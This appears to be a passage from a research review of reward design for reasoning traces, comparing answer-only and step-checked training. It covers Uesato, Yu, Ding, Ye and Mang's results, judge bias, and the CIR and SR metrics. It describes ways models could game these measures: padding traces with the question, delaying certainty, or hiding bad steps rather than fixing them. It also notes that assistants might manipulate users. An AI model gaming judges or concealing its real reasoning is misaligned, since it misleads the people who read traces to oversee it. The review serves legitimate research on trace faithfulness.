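In answer-based training, the model started from five worked examples and trained repeatedly on its own solutions that had the right answer, as in *STaR*. In step-based training, it learned to imitate the human-written solutions in GSM8K. At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions to a problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model picked one. All figures are percentages. The range in brackets runs from flaws both raters found to flaws at least one found.

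| Training | Picks the solution | Wrong answers | Right answers with a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own right answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 (7.9–31.7) |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 (4.8–18.0) |
| Human solutions, then own right answers | Majority vote | 20.2 | 12.1 (4.6–19.6) |
| Own right answers | Answer-trained reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 (2.1–22.8) |
| Human solutions | Answer-trained reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 (0.6–8.3) |
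| Human solutions | Step-trained reward model | 14.1 | 3.5 (0.5–6.5) |

Uesato and colleagues concluded that answer-based training is enough if only the answers matter. They argued that producing sound steps requires feedback on the steps or a reward model that imitates such feedback.

The first two rows give the main contrast, but one model learned from five worked solutions and the other from thousands. The third row is a fairer test of whether answer-only training does harm, because it adds that training to a model that had already learned from human solutions. The flawed share rose by 0.7 points, which isn't statistically significant. The raters also disagreed a lot. In the first row, the flawed share is four times as high if one rater's objection is enough to count a trace as flawed.

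The researchers were surprised that a reward model trained only to predict whether a solution would end in the right answer had step-level predictions that agreed more often with human step labels (85%) than with the answer labels (77%). They suspect that the model finds it easier to recognise a correct step than to work out the answer. Training the five-example model on this reward model's scores, instead of on right answers directly, cut its flawed share from 12.4% to 5.5%. Because the reward model had never seen the raters' labels, the improvement can't come from learning to please the raters.

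Whether the traces are sounder probably depends on the subject. In school mathematics, a bad step rarely leads to a right answer, so labelling the answer nearly amounts to labelling the steps. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may not carry over to tasks where bad behaviour helps get a good result.

They also give an example of a flaw that a simple program would miss because the arithmetic is correct. Tyrion changes his face mask twice each time he goes out, goes out three times a day, and needs to know how many masks he uses in two days. The model worked out 6 masks a day, wrote that there are 2 days in a day, and multiplied 6 by 2 to get 12.

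Sounder traces also helped when the models could decline questions. Uesato and colleagues let them decline the 30% on which the reward model was least confident. Among the remaining questions, final-answer error fell about fivefold for the model trained on human solutions and threefold for the one trained on its own right answers. A reward model may judge an answer better when it can rely on the steps, though they say this needs more investigation.

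### Whether the model uses what it writes

A trace can be valid and still have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured two further properties in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*.

Causal Importance of Reasoning, or CIR, measures how much the model's answer depends on its trace. The researchers cut the trace off after each token and force the model to answer at once. Let p_k be the probability that the model then gives its eventual answer after the first k tokens, and p_T the probability after the whole trace of T tokens. The score is

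$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the model gives its answer the same probability before the first word as after the last, CIR is 0. If the probability is 10% for the first half of the trace and 90% for the second half, CIR is 0.18 with natural logarithms or 0.27 with base 2.

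Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) measures whether someone else could get the answer from the trace. A program deletes the answer wherever it appears in the trace. GPT-4o-mini then uses the remaining text to reach an answer twice, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise.

Neither causal importance nor sufficiency measures whether the steps are valid. A flawed positive that reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the 6s could score well on both, because the model's answer may depend on the trace and a judge told to follow it exactly will reach 1/4 without seeing the question.

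Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and a Llama model with 3 billion, on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles with automatic answer checks. They used GRPO and rewarded only the answer. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks, which suggests that the model's answer was nearly fixed before it began to write.

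Both scores rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Tasks with clear traces before training also tended to have clear ones afterwards. In an extreme case, the Llama model trained on futoshiki, a number puzzle, ended up writing only "reasoning process here", a placeholder from its prompt.

To test whether the traces improved accuracy, the researchers trained a second set of models to answer without reasoning. On tasks where both scores ended below 0.15, these models did about as well as the ones that wrote traces. On the other tasks, the models trained to reason were more accurate by 18 points on average. A step check on the first group of tasks would therefore have graded text that made little difference to accuracy.

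The results were better in mathematics. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, answer-only training raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Most schemes for requiring valid steps have used mathematics problems, so the problem they face may be smaller than the ReasoningGym results suggest.

### Two remedies for unused reasoning

Yu and colleagues first tried showing the model some good reasoning before reinforcement learning. They chose eight tasks on which both scores had ended near zero, and had OpenAI's o3-mini explain solutions as if to a student. The model fine-tuned on the explanations without the final answers, then trained with answer-only rewards as before. The scores are approximate:

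| Explanations | CIR after training | SR after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy stopped at about 30% without the explanations and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets. Answer-only training preserved and extended the clear reasoning the model already had, so the model's starting point seems to matter at least as much as the reward.

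The second remedy adds either CIR or SR to the answer reward, whether or not the answer is right. With the weight that worked best, a clear trace with a wrong answer received the same reward as an unclear trace with a right one. Accuracy still matched that of answer-only training, and both scores improved. On tasks the model could hardly solve, the extra reward made the traces clearer but didn't reliably raise accuracy.

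A model can easily raise either measure without reasoning more soundly. It can raise SR by copying the question into its trace, because the judge then has the question both times. Yu and colleagues checked for this with a stricter version that also removes paraphrases of the question, and the gains remained. A model could raise CIR by keeping its answer uncertain until the last few words of the trace, whatever the earlier words contained.

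The strongest evidence against gaming is that training on one measure also raised the other. CIR uses the model's own probabilities and SR uses an outside judge, GPT-4o-mini, so a trick that raises one score shouldn't automatically raise the other. The researchers also compared GPT-4o-mini's scores with those of a newer OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-mini, and found a correlation of 0.97. That comparison seems to cover only the answer-only runs, so it doesn't show whether traces trained to score well with GPT-4o-mini would also score well with another judge.

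### Lucky answers add up

Measurements of what a model can do have a related flaw. Pass@N counts a problem as solved if any of N attempts gets the right answer, so lucky guesses raise the score more as N grows.

Mang and colleagues found this pattern in their model trained on answers alone, whose Pass@N on AIME 2024 kept rising as they sampled more solutions. Pass@N for the model whose training also required sound reasoning levelled off at about 64 solutions.

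Requiring a judge's approval only partly fixes this, because the judge's mistakes add up too. Suppose a judge misses 3% of flawed solutions, and a model writes 40 solutions to one problem that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. If the misses are independent, there is a 70% chance that the judge accepts at least one of the 40. The early levelling-off suggests that such misses didn't add up much for the answer-trained model, but they are a bigger worry for a model trained to satisfy a similar judge.

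### Judges that helped to set the reward

Mang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro at every stage, from writing the rubrics to judging which final solutions were sound. They compared its verdicts with those of human annotators, but a bias that the marking model picks up from Gemini can still raise the final score. For example, if Gemini tends to accept proofs that state their conclusions confidently, the rubric-trained model may learn to write such proofs, and Gemini will then count them as sound.

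Ding and colleagues have the same overlap. Qwen3-32B labelled the training data for their checker and later measured how many flaws remained. Part of any fall in its count could reflect traces that suit Qwen3-32B's taste. To guard against this, they also had people check a random sample of 20 right answers for each model and benchmark. These are the results for the 32-billion-parameter models:

| Benchmark | Judge: answer-only | Judge: FAPO | People: answer-only | People: FAPO |
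|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.5% | 7.1% | 4 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| AIME 2025 | 10.9% | 1.7% | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 45.7% | 42.0% | 10 of 20 | 7 of 20 |

The human counts point the same way on all three benchmarks and roughly match the judge's percentages, but they are too small to confirm the improvement. In 60 answers per model, people found 15 flawed traces after answer-only training and 9 after FAPO. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in six. Confirming a fall from 15.5% to 7.1% would take about 220 traces from each model, and even that assumes the traces are independent, which repeated solutions to the same 30 problems aren't.

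If the judge's figures are right, FAPO's benefit is larger than its gain in accuracy suggests. On AIME 2024, the share of all responses with both a correct answer and sound reasoning (accuracy times the share of correct answers without flaws) rose from 33% to 39%, while accuracy rose by 3.5 points. On GPQA-Diamond, this share rose from 28% to 31%, but more than two in five of FAPO's correct answers there still had flawed reasoning, perhaps because FAPO trained only on mathematics or because multiple-choice questions are easier to guess.

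A better design would use one judge to set the reward and an unrelated one to measure the result, with people checking a few hundred traces without knowing which model wrote them. Ye and colleagues come closer to this. They filtered rollouts with a process reward model built on Qwen and audited the results with Claude. They also had the smallest gain of the three, with flawed traces falling from 8% to 6%. They acknowledge that Claude can't replace careful human judgement, particularly on unsupported jumps between steps.

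### Flat at 30% or down to 8%

The two groups disagree about what answer-only training does to flawed reasoning. Starting from the same model, Ding and colleagues saw the flawed share of right answers stay near 30%, while Ye and colleagues saw it fall from 26% to 8%. Their measurements differed in several ways:

| | Ding and colleagues | Ye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Qwen3-32B | Claude |
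| Questions judged | The training questions | Test questions from five benchmarks, after training |
| Training questions | DAPO-Math | NuminaMath |

A strict judge could explain part of the gap. A judge with Gemini's 97% recall and 17% false-alarm rate would flag 38% of traces when 26% are flawed, and 23% when 8% are. It would overstate the share of flawed traces and understate the fall, but would still show a fall. Claude's recall and false-alarm rate in the audits by Ye and colleagues are unknown. They name Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge after training but only "Claude" before it, so a change of version might also account for some of the drop.

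The choice of questions probably matters more. In the human-checked solutions from Mang and colleagues, flaws were far more common on OlympiadBench than on MATH. The model that Ye and colleagues audited scored 81.6% on their MATH questions and 20.6% on AIME 2024 after training, so its correct answers came mostly from easier problems.

The mix of questions with right answers also changes during training. Suppose half of the training questions are easy and half are hard:

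| | Easy: right | Easy: flawed among right | Hard: right | Hard: flawed among right | Overall flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 25% | 4% | 60% | 28% |
| Late in training | 90% | 15% | 50% | 50% | 28% |

The model's reasoning has improved on both easy and hard questions, but the overall share of flawed positives hasn't changed, because many more of its right answers now come from hard questions. This would also explain why Ding and colleagues found that flawed positives were rarer on questions the model got right more often, but didn't become rarer as the model improved.

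Both figures could therefore be right about different things. The 8% is the relevant figure for deciding how far to trust a finished model on moderately hard questions, while the 30% is more relevant to whether a developer should add a step check to the reward, because the reward acts on the training questions. Running both judges on both sets of traces would show how much of the gap remains.

### Rewarding a trace changes what people can learn from it

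Even if the judge is perfect, a model that loses reward for a bad step can either stop making the mistake or just stop writing it down. If it only stops writing it down, the trace looks better but is less informative. This matters most to people who read traces to find out what a model is doing, for instance to catch it cheating on a test. An accurate record of bad reasoning is more useful to them than a tidy argument written to satisfy a judge. Uesato and colleagues noted in 2022 that a written trace need not represent the model's internal reasoning, particularly where a model might deceive.

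But they also argue that an assistant rewarded for users' overall satisfaction might learn to manipulate users into becoming easier to please. If people instead rate each action on its merits, later changes in what users want don't affect the reward for that action, so training doesn't encourage the manipulation. This protects against models that tamper with future feedback, but it doesn't stop a model from writing a step that merely looks good to the judge reading it now.

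One reply to the objection is to check only what the model writes for the reader and leave its working alone. Many recent models already reason at length in a marked-off section and then write out a solution. Developers could limit a step check to that solution, as DeepSeek limited its helpfulness reward to the final summary.

Ding and colleagues give an example of what such a check would encounter. Qwen3-1.7B had to find a + b + c for distinct numbers a, b and c such that x² + ax + 1 = 0 and x² + bx + c = 0 share a real root, as do x² + x + a = 0 and x² + cx + b = 0. After its private reasoning, the model wrote a solution that showed the second shared root to be 1 divided by the first. It then assumed, without justification, that the first root was 1 and reached the right answer, −3.

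The missing argument is short. The two roots of x² + ax + 1 = 0 multiply to 1, so the second shared root also solves that equation. Subtracting x² + x + a = 0 from it gives (a − 1)(x − 1) = 0. If a were 1, neither equation would have a real root, so the shared root must be 1. A check on the written solution could require these lines without reading the private reasoning, whether the model had worked them out there or guessed.

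Judging only the written solution gives a reader a sound argument for the answer, which is what a student or a mathematician needs, but it doesn't guarantee that the model found the answer that way. The step reward also still affects the private reasoning. GRPO applies one advantage to every token in a rollout, so private reasoning that comes before an approved solution becomes more likely too, even though the judge never graded it. A developer could limit the step reward to the tokens of the written solution and train the private reasoning on the answer alone, but that is the same answer-only training that left many of the traces in Yu and colleagues' experiments unused.
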